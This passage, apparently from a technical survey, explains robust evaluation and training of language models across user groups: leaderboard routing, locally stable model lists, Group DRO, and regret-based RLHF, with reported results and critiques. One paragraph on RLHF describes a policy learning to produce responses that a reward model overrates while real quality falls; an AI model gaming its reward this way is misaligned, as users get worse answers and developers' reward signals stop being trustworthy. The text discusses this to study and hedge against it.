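The evaluator can calculate σ, the typical error of the loss predictions, and ν, the typical size of the weights. The other three terms describe the missing traits. C_Y × σ is how much knowing them would typically change the loss predictions, C_D × ν is how much it would change the weights, and c is the correlation between these changes. (Lin and colleagues write ρ for c, which has nothing to do with the tolerance.)

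In the earlier example, experienced users have a loss of 0.10 and beginners have a loss of 0.30. Beginners make up half of the sample but four fifths of the target. Nothing in the texts distinguishes the two groups, so every weight is 1 and the adjusted estimate is 0.20. Knowing who is a beginner would change every loss prediction by 0.10 and every weight by 0.6, to 1.6 for beginners and 0.4 for experienced users. The two changes are perfectly correlated, so c = 1 and the correction is 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.06. Adding this to the estimate gives the true loss of 0.26. A trait needs no correction if it is equally common in both populations or has no effect on the loss.

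The evaluator can't observe the missing traits, but can hide some known features, measure how much the predictions and weights change, and assume that the missing traits matter about as much as those features. This assumption is a judgement, like the choice of a tolerance.

Lin and colleagues used scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, to predict how well GPT-4.1, now an old model, would do on altered versions of the problems. They expected that it had seen the originals in training. The standard adjustment, reweighting, gave estimates that were too high, especially for problems whose underlying logic had changed. Most of the text representations showed almost no difference between these problems and the originals, so reweighting barely changed the estimate. A large enough allowance for missing traits brought the estimate into line with the true performance, but the researchers used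 the true performance to find the right size. The experiment therefore measures how much the standard adjustment missed, but doesn't test whether an evaluator could have chosen the allowance in advance.

The training experiments give a better idea of how much pessimism hurts performance. Lin and colleagues trained simple linear models to minimize the bound, using allowances of different sizes. In Amazon product reviews, they hid known traits, so they knew how much the missing traits mattered. The advantage over the standard adjustment grew with the true strength of those traits. In two other data sets, they had to guess how much the missing traits mattered. In one, the models judged how positive a sentence sounds to a reader, and the writers in the target population had meant to sound less positive. In the other, the models were trained on Reddit to recognise hate speech on the site Gab.

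In both tasks, a moderate allowance improved performance on the target and a larger one reduced it. The best value of c × C_Y × C_D was about 0.8 for the sentences and 0.06 for hate speech, so an allowance that works for one task can be more than ten times too large for another. As with the tolerance, a small sample from the target can help an evaluator choose the allowance.

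## Pluralistic leaderboards: offering several models instead of one compromise

Most of the methods so far give every user the same model, or one drawn from the same lottery. A service that knows a user's group or task can instead pick the best model for that group or task. If it doesn't know either, it can offer a short list of models and let users choose.

### When the service knows the group

Let sₖ(m) be the score of model m in group k, and suppose the service gives each group its highest-scoring model. Then

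max over m′ of sₖ(m′) ≥ sₖ(m) for every group k and model m, so

Σₖ wₖ × (max over m′ of sₖ(m′)) ≥ w·s(m) for every mixture w

Routing by group is therefore at least as good as any single model or lottery on every mixture, since a lottery's score is an average of the models' scores. The service doesn't have to choose a tolerance to get this benefit. With models A and B from the first example, routing averages 0.766 on the observed mixture, compared with 0.72 for A alone. At ρ = 0.10, its worst-case value is 0.752, compared with 0.704 for B alone.

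The argument assumes that the service knows the true scores, but it doesn't for small groups. Suppose 55% of Russian speakers prefer the overall winner to some rival, and there are 14 Russian votes on the pair, about the average in the LMArena data. The rival gets more votes 26% of the time, and the votes tie 20% of the time. If the service routed Russian speakers to whichever model got more of their votes, it would often send them to the worse one.

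The extreme case is a separate ranking for each user. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) computed these for 115 Chatbot Arena users. Their average correlation with the overall ranking was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo, a rating system from chess that updates after every vote. The paper concludes that overall rankings fail most users. But much of the apparent disagreement between users is probably noise. Each user had sent only about 59 prompts, so each of the 20 models appeared about six times per user, and the two methods gave very different correlations from the same votes. Some of the disagreement may be real, because predicting a user's ranking from their topics and writing style gave 12% less error than using the average ranking for Bradley–Terry, and 35% less for Elo. However, that test had only 18 users, and the researchers had also used those users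 to choose the prediction model.

Matching users to models also raises a privacy problem. Few people want to tell a chatbot their age or politics, and a service that infers their preferences instead has to learn from their conversations. *PersonalizedRouter* (2025), for example, trains on users' queries and feedback because it has no access to their profiles. A company that offers several models also has to test and update all of them.

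### Rankings for a single prompt

A prompt reveals the task but little about the person. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to read a prompt and predict every model's Bradley–Terry strength on it. An ordinary ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes to become stable. Only 0.6% of the site's prompts concern the database language SQL, so a separate SQL ranking would take around a million votes in total. The trained model avoids the need for a separate ranking by learning from votes on similar prompts. Its training data contained 1.5 million votes on 130 models.

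It can also rank models for any mix of prompts, such as a company's own chat logs. It averages the predicted win rates over the prompts and then fits one set of strengths to the averages. This reweights prompts instead of age groups. For Chinese prompts and for mathematics, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from actual votes.

In January 2025, the team entered four versions on Chatbot Arena as routers that sent each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. The best version scored 1389 and the best single model 1364, a 25-point lead that corresponds to winning about 53.6% of head-to-head votes. It also beat two larger versions, which the team says could be due to chance, so its true lead over the best single model is probably smaller. The gap was 51 points when each system was judged by its weakest category.

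Arena now runs its own router, called Max. Arena's *Introducing Max* reports that it took first place on the overall leaderboard with a score of 1500. Arena used its own users' votes both to train Max and to score it, so a service with different users might gain less. Max also needs retraining because each version covers only the models available when Arena trained it. Arena's *Multimodal Max* says the company does this periodically.

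Most of the gain seems to come from recognising the kind of task. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMRouterBench*, compared routing methods on a common set of models and questions. *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) gives the averages:

| Who answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model | 68.0% |
| Best router | 71.9% |
| Best model for each dataset, chosen in hindsight | 73.1% |
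| A correct model for each question, whenever there is one | 91.6% |

The best router achieved about three quarters of the gain available from knowing the dataset. Luck explains part of the large gap in the last row, because with 20 models, one will often guess right. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) tested 21 routers and likewise found that they learn broad patterns of ability but can't predict which model will succeed on a particular hard question.

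Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 recent models twice on 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi, and counted a question as correct only if the model got it right both times. The best single model got 245 right, and other models could answer 29 of the questions it missed. Assigning one model to each of seven task types recovered 21 of those 29, and assigning by language as well recovered 2 more. A cheaper fixed assignment got 262 right for $3.33, compared with $7.69 for the best single model. Lee chose the assignments and scored them on the same questions, which inflates the accuracy gain but affects the cost saving less.

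A fixed table that assigns one model to each task type is therefore a sensible place to start, but it can't help when two people type the same prompt and want different kinds of answers.

### Weights that users set themselves

A team that knows its own mix of tasks can supply the mixture w itself. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool for this from the LMArena votes. They sorted the prompts into 53 categories. Users can select, exclude or add weight to categories and see the ranking change as they do.

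The choice of categories can matter a lot. Software development and AI made up about 30% of the prompts. Most category rankings resembled the overall one, but the ranking for data processing and analysis had a correlation of only 0.60 with it. Three of the eight Claude models were in the top five for data processing, though none was in the overall top 20. The overall ranking would have been a poor guide for a company that mainly processes data.

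Jung and colleagues asked ten people, most of them AI practitioners, to choose a model with the tool. The participants often removed subcategories that didn't fit their work and read example prompts before trusting a result. One ignored a model's 100% win rate in mathematics education because it was based on so few votes. Others might be less careful, and the tool lets a team adjust the weights until its favourite model wins. A team can reduce this temptation by fixing the weights before it looks at the ranking, then using the break-even tolerance to see how much the weights would have to change to alter the choice.

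New weights also can't correct the votes within a category. When exactly one of two answers to a mathematics problem was right, voters who picked a winner chose the right one only 74% of the time.

### Different voters, identical votes

Some differences between users don't appear in the prompt or in any label. Haghtalab and colleagues start with two invented populations that rank six models, a to f.

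In Profile 1, 60% of users rank the models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order.

In Profile 2, each of these rankings belongs to 10% of users:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a b c f d e | c b d f e a | c d a f b e | a e b f d c | b e d f a c |
| a d e f c b | a d e f b c | b c e f a d | b c e f d a | a c d f e b |

In both profiles, every model beats every model later in the alphabet by 60 to 40. For example, a is ahead of b in six of the ten rankings in Profile 2. Bradley–Terry therefore ranks the models a, b, c, d, e, f in both profiles. The margin matrices are identical, so a maximal lottery picks a alone in both.

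Suppose users try the top three models and keep the one they like best. In Profile 2, every user finds their favourite, which is a for 50% of users, b for 30% and c for 20%. In Profile 1, the top three are the models that 40% of users like least.

If each person casts only one vote, no method can tell the two profiles apart. Two votes from the same person are enough, because everyone who prefers f to a in Profile 1 also prefers e to b, while nobody who prefers f to a in Profile 2 prefers e to b.

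### Local stability

Haghtalab and colleagues want a list that leaves out no model with a large following. A list of k models is locally stable if, for every model x that is not on it,

share of users who prefer x to every model on the list ≤ 1/k

The stability ratio is k times the largest such share, so a list is stable if its ratio is at most 1. In Profile 1, the list a, b, c has a ratio of 3 × 0.40 = 1.2, because 40% of users prefer f to all three. A stable list of three must include both a and f. A ranking is stable if its top k models form a stable list for every k.

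The condition is weak for short lists. It rules out nothing at k = 1, and at k = 2 it allows up to half of the users to be ignored, so the list a, b is stable in Profile 1. It also protects only users who agree on a model. If 40% of users dislike everything on a list of five but split evenly between three omitted models, only about 13% of users favor each of those models, so the list can still be stable.

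Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2019) found in *Group Fairness in Committee Selection* that some populations have no stable list of a given size. Suppose there are three equal factions, each with three models that it prefers to all others. Within each faction, a third of the members rank their models x, y, z, a third y, z, x and a third z, x, y. A list of five can include two models for at most two factions, so some faction gets one model or none. If that faction gets only x, two thirds of its members prefer z. Those members make up 22% of all users, more than the 20% that stability allows.

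### How to build a nearly stable list

Cheng and colleagues found that a lottery over lists can always be stable. If one draws a user and a list at random, the chance that the user prefers a given model to the whole list is at most 1/k. Jiang, Munagala and Wang (2019), in *Approximately Stable Committee Selection*, turned such lotteries into a single list by a method called iterated rounding, which Haghtalab and colleagues adapt to pairwise votes. It works in rounds:

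1. Compute a stable lottery over lists that fill half of the k places.
2. Choose one list from the lottery. A user counts as satisfied if the chosen list is at least as good for them as a quarter or more of the lottery's lists. Choose the list that satisfies the most users.
3. Set the satisfied users aside and repeat with the remaining users and half of the remaining places.

Each user is dissatisfied with at most the worst quarter of the lottery's lists. A random list therefore leaves at most a quarter of users dissatisfied on average, so at least one list leaves no more than a quarter dissatisfied. The first round therefore starts with all users, the second with at most a quarter of them, the third with at most a sixteenth, and so on.

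Now take a user who is satisfied with the chosen list but prefers an omitted model x to everything on it. This user must also prefer x to at least a quarter of the lottery's lists. Since the lottery is stable, such users make up at most 4/(number of places in the round) of the users in that round. Round t fills k/2ᵗ places, so over all the rounds the share of users who prefer x is at most

Σₜ (1/4)ᵗ⁻¹ × 4 × 2ᵗ/k = (8 + 4 + 2 + …)/k = 16/k

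Haghtalab and colleagues estimate everything from a sample of users, which adds an error ε. This error raises the 16 to 18.97 at ε = 0.01 and to 39.2 at ε = 0.05. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons per user grows in proportion to k/ε², and 1/ε² is 10,000 at ε = 0.01.

To build a ranking, the paper computes lists of doubling size (1, 2, 4, 8 models and so on) and places them one after another, leaving out repeats. The top k models always include a complete list of at least k/4 models, so the bound is four times as large. The paper also tries a simpler method that adds one model at a time for the users who are still dissatisfied, but it has no such guarantee.

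These guarantees have little practical value at the size of a real leaderboard. The bound of 16/k is above 100% for any list with fewer than 16 models, and the bound for rankings is above 100% for fewer than 64. Better proofs could lower these bounds, but Jiang, Munagala and Wang showed that no method can guarantee a factor below 2 for every population. The case for the method therefore depends on how it performs in experiments.

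### The LMArena simulation

The algorithm decides which models to show each user next, so Haghtalab and colleagues couldn't run it on LMArena's recorded votes and simulated users instead. For each of the 20 largest prompt categories, they computed a Bradley–Terry ranking of the top 20 models. They assigned each simulated user to one category and a randomly altered copy of that category's ranking. The parameter φ controlled how much the copies differed from the original, with nearly exact copies at 0.1 and large differences at 0.9.

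| φ | Lists from Bradley–Terry that were unstable | Lists from the new methods that were unstable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | top 4 and top 5 | none |
| 0.5 | top 5 | none |
| 0.9 | none | none |

The new methods did far better than their guarantees, but the published rankings suggest that Bradley–Terry's failures were mild. At φ = 0.1, the omitted model was a March 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Bradley–Terry ranked sixth even though it was first in the two largest categories, with 30% of the users between them. About 27% of users therefore preferred it to all of the top four, which is more than the 25% allowed. The second choices in those two categories were the later Gemini 2.5 Pro and a version of GPT-4o, which were Bradley–Terry's top two. Most of that 27% could still have had their second choice, and for more than half of them it was a later version of the same model.

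Local stability measures how many people prefer an omitted model but not how strongly they prefer it, so the test is too sensitive when a leaderboard contains several versions of one model. Profile 1, where the excluded users get their three least favourite models, supports the method much more strongly than the simulation does.

The method also requires many comparisons from each voter. In one run for a list of five, with φ = 0.5, half of the simulated users made 38 or more comparisons. In the data that Gârbacea and colleagues used, only 115 of 13,383 people had cast at least 25 votes. The simpler method is more realistic, with a median of 5 comparisons per user in one run, although it needed 74,150 users. The simulated users were also perfectly consistent, while real voters may change their minds from one prompt to the next.

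### Which users each method protects

| | Robust lottery | Stable ranking |
|---|---|---|
| What a user gets | one model, drawn at random | a list to choose from |
| Whom it protects | the average user | any faction above a certain size that agrees on an omitted model |
| Group labels | needed | not needed |
| Populations covered | every mixture within ρ of the observed one | the population sampled |
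| Votes needed | one per person is enough | several from the same person |

Suppose the two factions in Profile 1 have labels. At any tolerance up to 0.10, model a wins at least half of the votes on every mixture, so the robust lottery always picks model a. This gives the smaller faction, with 40% of users, its least favourite model. A stable list of three models includes that faction's favourite, but users have to find it themselves, and someone who always takes the first model on the list gets no benefit.

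The promise of a stable ranking weakens when the population shifts. If a share ρ of users is replaced, the following of an omitted model can grow by at most ρ, even if the newcomers have tastes that nobody in the sample had. For a list that was exactly stable,

share who prefer an omitted model ≤ 1/k + ρ

so the stability ratio can rise from 1 to 1 + kρ. After a shift of 0.2, like the one in ChatGPT's topics, the limit for a list of five rises from 20% to 40%, and for a list of ten from 10% to 30%. Longer lists still have the lower limit, but it is further from what they originally promised.

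An evaluator with group labels can be more precise by measuring, for each omitted model, the share of users in each group who prefer it to every model on the list. The worst-case share is then the share on w0 plus ρ times the spread between groups, by the same closed form as before. In Profile 1, the list a, b becomes unstable once ρ exceeds 0.10, because more than half of the users may then prefer f to both. The list a, f stays stable on every mixture of the two factions.

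A list that is stable within every labelled group is stable on every mixture of them, because the overall share of users who prefer an omitted model to the whole list is an average of the groups' shares. One way to build such a list is to combine a stable list from each group. With four languages and five models per language, the combined list has at most 20 models, and on any mixture, no more than 20% of users prefer any given omitted model to the whole list. A service that can detect the user's language needs to show only the five models for that language. The list also protects unlabelled factions within each language, provided their shares of that language's users stay the same.

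## Training one policy to hold up across user groups

A company that runs only one model can't route users by group or offer them a list of models. But if it trains that model itself, it can change what the model learns by giving some groups' data more weight than others', rather than having to choose among finished models.

Let Lₖ(θ) be the average loss in group k of a model with parameters θ. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the observed mixture, Σₖ w0ₖLₖ(θ). Group-robust training looks for

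min over θ of max over w of Σₖ wₖLₖ(θ)

where w can be any mixture in the ambiguity set. Most algorithms treat this as a game between two players who take turns. One player shifts weight towards the groups with high losses, and the other updates the model to reduce the weighted loss. A common rule for the weights is

new weight of group k ∝ old weight × e^(ηLₖ)

where η is a step size and the weights are rescaled to add to one. With equal weights, η = 1 and losses of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60, one round changes the weights to 0.27, 0.33 and 0.40. If the losses stayed the same for ten rounds, the last group would have a weight of 0.87. In practice its loss falls as the model trains on it, and the weights start to move elsewhere.

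### From bird photographs to survey answers

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used this scheme, called Group DRO, to stop networks from relying on misleading cues. One task was to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds in the training photographs appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 photographs showed a waterbird on land. The other tasks were recognising hair colour (CelebA) and judging whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI).

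Robust training did little at first on two of the three tasks. The networks were large enough to fit nearly all the training data in every group, so no group had a high training loss for the weights to respond to. The method worked well once the researchers stopped training early:

| Data | Ordinary training, average accuracy | Ordinary training, worst group | Group DRO, average accuracy | Group DRO, worst group |
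|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.3% | 60.0% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.8% | 41.1% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.5% | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Sagawa and colleagues report that Group DRO lowers average accuracy by 1 to 3 points, but they compared it with ordinary training that also stopped early. The drop is 1 to 4 points relative to the fully trained networks in the table.

In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) applied the scheme to language models trained on human preferences. They built on direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the response people preferred and lowers that of the one they rejected. Their main experiment used five countries as the groups (Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan) and took preferences from survey answers. With a small model, Gemma-2B, robust training lowered the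 loss and raised the accuracy in the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries.

The prompts named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each one, though all the countries shared its limited capacity. The problem is harder when a user's group is unknown, because the same response has to work for everyone who sends the same prompt. Ramesh and colleagues also found that robust training has no significant advantage when the groups are similar in size and difficulty.

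### Limiting how far the weights can move

Both methods train only for the worst-served group. This corresponds to unlimited tolerance (ρ = 1), where the worst mixture consists entirely of that group, however small the group is.

With a smaller tolerance, the closed form for total variation distance gives the objective

average loss on w0 + ρ × (highest group loss − lowest group loss)

as long as the best-served group has a share of at least ρ. To minimize it, the developer trains with the observed shares after moving ρ from the best-served group to the worst-served one, and updates this choice as the losses change. The formula subtracts the lowest group loss, but it doesn't reward the model for getting worse in that group, because the group's remaining weight is never negative.

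Under Kullback–Leibler divergence, the worst mixture gives group k a weight proportional to w0ₖe^(Lₖ/λ), where λ depends on the radius. This resembles the common rule, but the calculation starts from the observed shares every time, so the weights can't drift further and further away. For the same three losses and observed shares of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the training weights are:

| Ambiguity set | Group 1, loss 0.20 | Group 2, loss 0.40 | Group 3, loss 0.60 |
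|---|---|---|---|
| Observed mixture only | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Total variation, ρ = 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kullback–Leibler, radius 0.027 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Every mixture | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The total variation weights jump whenever one group replaces another as the best or worst served. A developer can smooth these jumps by moving the weights only part of the way to their new values at each step.

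Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, train language models with several kinds of bounded ambiguity sets. A Kullback–Leibler set leads to weights on the training examples, a chi-square set adds a search over a single number, and a Wasserstein set instead adds a gradient penalty. They report better results than earlier methods on preference mixtures that weren't in the training data. However, their sets contain distributions over individual examples, not over groups, so the adversary can again put more weight on examples that turned out badly by chance.

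### Hedging against an unreliable reward

Group weights don't help if the training signal is wrong. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between responses, train a reward model to predict those choices, and train the language model to produce responses with high predicted rewards. The language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. If training goes on long enough, the policy learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates, so the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality falls.

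Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, hedge against errors in the reward model by minimizing worst-case regret. For each prompt, they consider every set of rewards whose differences from the predicted rewards, added up over all responses, come to at most δ. The regret of a policy π under one such set of rewards s is

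(highest expected reward of any policy under s) − (expected reward of π under s)

Both terms in the regret use the same rewards, so if every response to a prompt is 0.5 worse than predicted, every policy loses 0.5 and the regret doesn't change. Worst-case value falls by 0.5, even though no policy could have avoided the loss.

The regret depends only on each response's mean reward, so a response that half of users rate 1 and half rate 0 counts the same as one that everybody rates 0.5. The problem can also be solved separately for each prompt, because the adversary has a separate budget δ for each one. This is only an approximation for a real language model, which can't set its probabilities for each prompt independently because the same parameters affect its answers to many prompts.

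Take a prompt with three possible responses, predicted rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.3, and δ = 0.5:

| Rule | Probabilities | Lowest expected reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted reward | (1, 0, 0) | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Best worst-case value (DRO) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Lowest worst-case regret | (0.7, 0.3, 0) | 0.59 | 0.21 |

An adversary who wants to lower the expected reward makes the policy's most likely response worse, so DRO splits the probability evenly between the top two responses, even though one has a higher predicted reward. An adversary who wants to raise regret improves a response that the policy rarely gives. Minimizing regret therefore also hedges, but it still favours the response with the higher predicted reward. If the predictions are right, its policy gets an average reward of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for DRO's. Wang and colleagues prove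 that whenever the reward model ranks the responses correctly, the regret policy's true reward is at least as high as DRO's, even if the predicted values are off.

### The correction as a bonus

For a fixed policy, the most damaging change is to add the whole budget δ to the response with the highest value of

predicted reward − δ × its current probability

In the example, when the policy always gives the first response, the three responses have values of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.3, so the adversary picks the second. Training against this adversary adds a bonus of 0.5 to the second response's reward, which raises it to 1.3 and makes the policy choose that response more often. When the policy gives the first response with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, both have a value of 0.65, so neither is a better target for the adversary.

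A language model has far too many possible responses to search for the best target, so Wang and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt and divide the bonus among them, giving more to those with higher values. They also increase the budget as the policy moves away from the initial model, since the reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it learned from. The bonus uses probabilities that the training software already calculates, so it adds little computation.

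As δ grows, the exact solution approaches equal probabilities for all possible responses, nearly all of which would be gibberish for a language model. The method makes sense with a large budget only because the bonus goes to responses that the model produces.

The experiment used a small policy, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and a reward model that agreed with a separate evaluator on 85.7% of pairs. The table gives the highest reward from the evaluator that each method reached, and the predicted reward at that point, both as improvements over the initial policy. PPO and GRPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods with no robust correction. (The "groups" in GRPO's full name, group relative policy optimization, are sets of responses to one prompt, not groups of users.)

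| Method | Evaluator's reward at its peak | Predicted reward at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| DRO | 0.79 | 2.55 |
| Regret, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 | 2.42 |
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 |

The full method beat GRPO by 0.16, but the version closest to the theory, which gives the whole bonus to one response, did worse than both PPO and GRPO. So the gain depends on how the researchers implemented the correction as well as on the choice of regret. They also chose the full method's settings by grid search. Measuring each method at its peak assumes a developer knows when to stop training, which requires a good evaluator. The evaluator here was another reward model, so the results don't show what people would prefer.

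The quality of the reward model also matters. When it agreed with the evaluator on 95.2% of pairs, all the methods performed about equally well, because there was little error to hedge against.

### From uncertain rewards to uncertain mixtures

Wang and colleagues consider uncertainty in the rewards, not in the shares of user groups, but a change in those shares also changes the mean reward. If group k gives a response the reward rₖ, the response's mean reward on mixture w is Σₖ wₖrₖ. Moving a share ρ of users between groups changes this mean by at most ρ times the difference between the highest and lowest rₖ.

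Adding these limits over all responses gives a budget that covers every mixture within ρ. If the groups' rewards for three responses differ by 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, a tolerance of 0.20 requires δ = 0.30. This budget is safe but too pessimistic, because it allows reward changes that no mix of users could produce. It also lets the adversary choose a different change for each prompt, whereas a real population has the same mixture across all prompts. Restricting the adversary to one mixture would remove the excess pessimism, but the problem could no longer be solved one prompt at a time, and the simple bonus would no longer be exact. The developer would have to estimate the best policy for each corner of W(ρ).

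The idea of comparing policies under the same rewards applies here too, as does a limitation of using means. A response that 90% of users love and 10% hate can have a high mean reward, so a policy with low regret may give it to everyone.

### When the worst group keeps changing

The two-player scheme needs to know which group is currently worst served, and this changes as the model learns. Zang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust LLM Post-Training*, measured how often. Their groups are data sources, such as mathematics or code, instead of kinds of people. The table shows how often the source with the highest smoothed loss, or the lowest smoothed reward, changed per 1,000 training steps:

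| Kind of training | Average changes | Range across experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating example responses | 41 | 3 to 124 |
| Direct preference optimization | 31 | 13 to 53 |
| Reinforcement learning | 20 | 0 to 32 |

Some of these changes probably happen when the sources are nearly tied, so picking the wrong one makes little difference. Others are large enough to matter. In one run with two sources, a set of abstract puzzles called Arc started with higher rewards than an arithmetic game called Countdown but later fell behind it.

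Zang and colleagues' method has two parts, a sampler that picks which source to train on next and an optimizer that takes an ordinary gradient step on the chosen data. The sampler sees only the loss on the data just used. Rescoring every source at every step would be more accurate but expensive, so it keeps a running average of each source's recent losses and picks the source with the highest

recent average loss + allowance for uncertainty

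The allowance is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the sampler has recently picked the source, with older picks counting less. Suppose the allowance is 0.3/√N. A source with an average loss of 0.50 and N = 9 scores 0.60, while one with an average loss of 0.42 and N = 1 scores 0.72. The sampler picks the second source because its loss may have risen since the last check.

With three sources and 1,000 steps, the theoretically recommended memory length is about 55 steps. That is longer than the average time between changes of the worst source in all three kinds of training, so the running averages could lag behind. In practice, Zang and colleagues use smoothing that responds faster. They also mix several sources in each batch, because a large batch from one source can make the model forget what it learned from the others. The sampler barely increased the average time per step,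 from 21.90 seconds when sampling all sources equally to 21.94 seconds.

### Regret over training steps

Despite the title of Zang and colleagues' paper, its "regret" is different from regret on a mixture. Let θₜ be the model at step t and θ* the model with the lowest worst-group loss. The regret of a training run with T steps is

Σₜ [ max over k of Lₖ(θₜ) − max over k of Lₖ(θ*) ]

Zang and colleagues' measure compares the highest loss among the sources at each step with what the best model would have achieved, then adds up the differences. Earlier work used a more lenient measure, which adds up each source's loss over the whole run before taking the maximum. Suppose two sources alternate between losses of 0.6 and 0.2, so that one is always at 0.6 and each averages 0.4. If the best model's highest loss on any source is also 0.4, the lenient measure is zero, while Zang and colleagues' measure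 grows by 0.2 per step.

Both measures compare the model with a single benchmark, θ*, which minimizes worst-case loss, whereas regret on a mixture compares it with the best model for that mixture. A run can therefore have no training regret and still end with high mixture regret. In the earlier example of the coin and the constant 0.1, the estimate 0.5 minimizes worst-case loss, so it has no training regret. Its regret on the constant is 0.16, compared with 0.04 for the minimax-regret estimate of 0.3.

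If some sources are inherently harder, the sampler has the problem that Oren and colleagues found with news and reviews, and subtracting a baseline from each source's loss would help. One rival method that Zang and colleagues tested does this by first training a specialist model for each source. In preference optimization, the better version of this method reached 80.3% accuracy on the worst source with one model and 77.4% with another, compared with 79.3% and 77.4% for the new sampler. The new sampler needs no specialists, so it takes less compute. But worst-source accuracy isn't regret, so these results don't show which method has lower mixture regret.

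Zang and colleagues prove that, with K sources and T training steps, their method's regret is at most on the order of K^(1/4)T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on average regret per step is therefore on the order of (K/T)^(1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. With three sources, 1,000 steps and all constants set to one, this bound is 0.23 for losses between 0 and 1, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

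The slow rate comes from a conflict between the two players. A higher learning rate speeds up learning, but it also changes the model faster and so makes old loss estimates less accurate. Zang and colleagues also prove that no method with the same limited feedback can guarantee a better rate. An earlier method of theirs achieves a regret of order √(KT) by rescoring all the saved data with the current model, which takes longer at every step.

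### What the proofs assume about the model

Like the earlier guarantees for minimax regret, these require each group's loss to be convex in the model's parameters, meaning that averaging two sets of parameters never gives a higher loss than the average of their losses. Ramesh and colleagues' guarantee covers training only the final layer of a language model. Training the other layers makes the loss non-convex, and averaging the parameters of two good networks can then produce a bad one. This matters because the proofs bound the loss of the parameters averaged over the training run. Developers usually deploy the parameters from the end of the run instead.

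Without convexity, the game may never converge. For example, training might be able to reach only two models, A and B, where A has a loss of 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, and B has the reverse. When A is the current model, the weights shift to group 2 and training switches to B. The weights then shift to group 1, and training switches back to A. Whichever model training ends on, one group has a loss of 1. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm would instead draw one of the two models at random, which gives each group an expected loss of 0.5.

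### What the average user pays

Zang and colleagues compared their sampler with uniform sampling, which trains on all sources equally often. These are the main results, as accuracy in per cent:

| Training and model | Worst source, uniform | Worst source, new sampler | Average, uniform | Average, new sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.2 | 28.5 | 39.4 | 37.9 |
| Imitation, Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1 | 24.2 | 26.0 | 25.3 |
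| Preferences, Qwen2.5-3B | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Preferences, Llama 3.2 3B | 73.8 | 77.4 | 81.1 | 81.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on puzzles, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.9 | 21.8 | 29.0 | 28.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on common sense, GLM4-9B | 77.9 | 84.9 | 84.1 | 87.7 |

Accuracy on the worst source rose in all six settings, and average accuracy fell in three. Much of the largest gain, 7 points, may be due to chance. The worst-source accuracies reported for the model with that gain all correspond to whole numbers of questions out of 86, so the gain would be a difference of six questions. Zang and colleagues report repeated runs for only one setting, preference training with Qwen2.5-3B, where the gain was 2.6 points with a standard deviation of 1.0 over three runs.

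Fixed weights, a much simpler method, sometimes did better than the new sampler. In preference training with Llama 3.2 3B, they reached 80.2% in the worst source, compared with 77.4% for the sampler, and the two averages were almost the same. With Qwen2.5-3B, however, fixed weights did worse than uniform sampling. They are worth trying before building anything adaptive, but they don't always help.

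The first row shows how much accuracy can be lost elsewhere by protecting the worst source. This setting had two tests, one on mathematics and one on following instructions. If the same test was harder for both models, the new sampler raised accuracy on it from 27.2% to 28.5% and lowered accuracy on the other from 51.6% to 47.3%. The robust model is then better on average only if the harder task makes up more than 76% of use. Starting from an even split, the mix would have to shift by 0.26, somewhat more than ChatGPT's topics changed over a year. A company that expects a smaller shift is better off keeping the ordinary model.

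Bounded tolerances are meant to avoid such bad trades. Ramesh and colleagues suggest a similar compromise using a parameter that trades worst-group performance against average performance, but they leave open how to set it. A developer can train versions of the model at a few tolerances, including zero, and measure each one on held-out data from every group. Because these versions are finished models, the developer can then use the closed-form formula for a short list to compare their worst-case regret, which doesn't require convexity.
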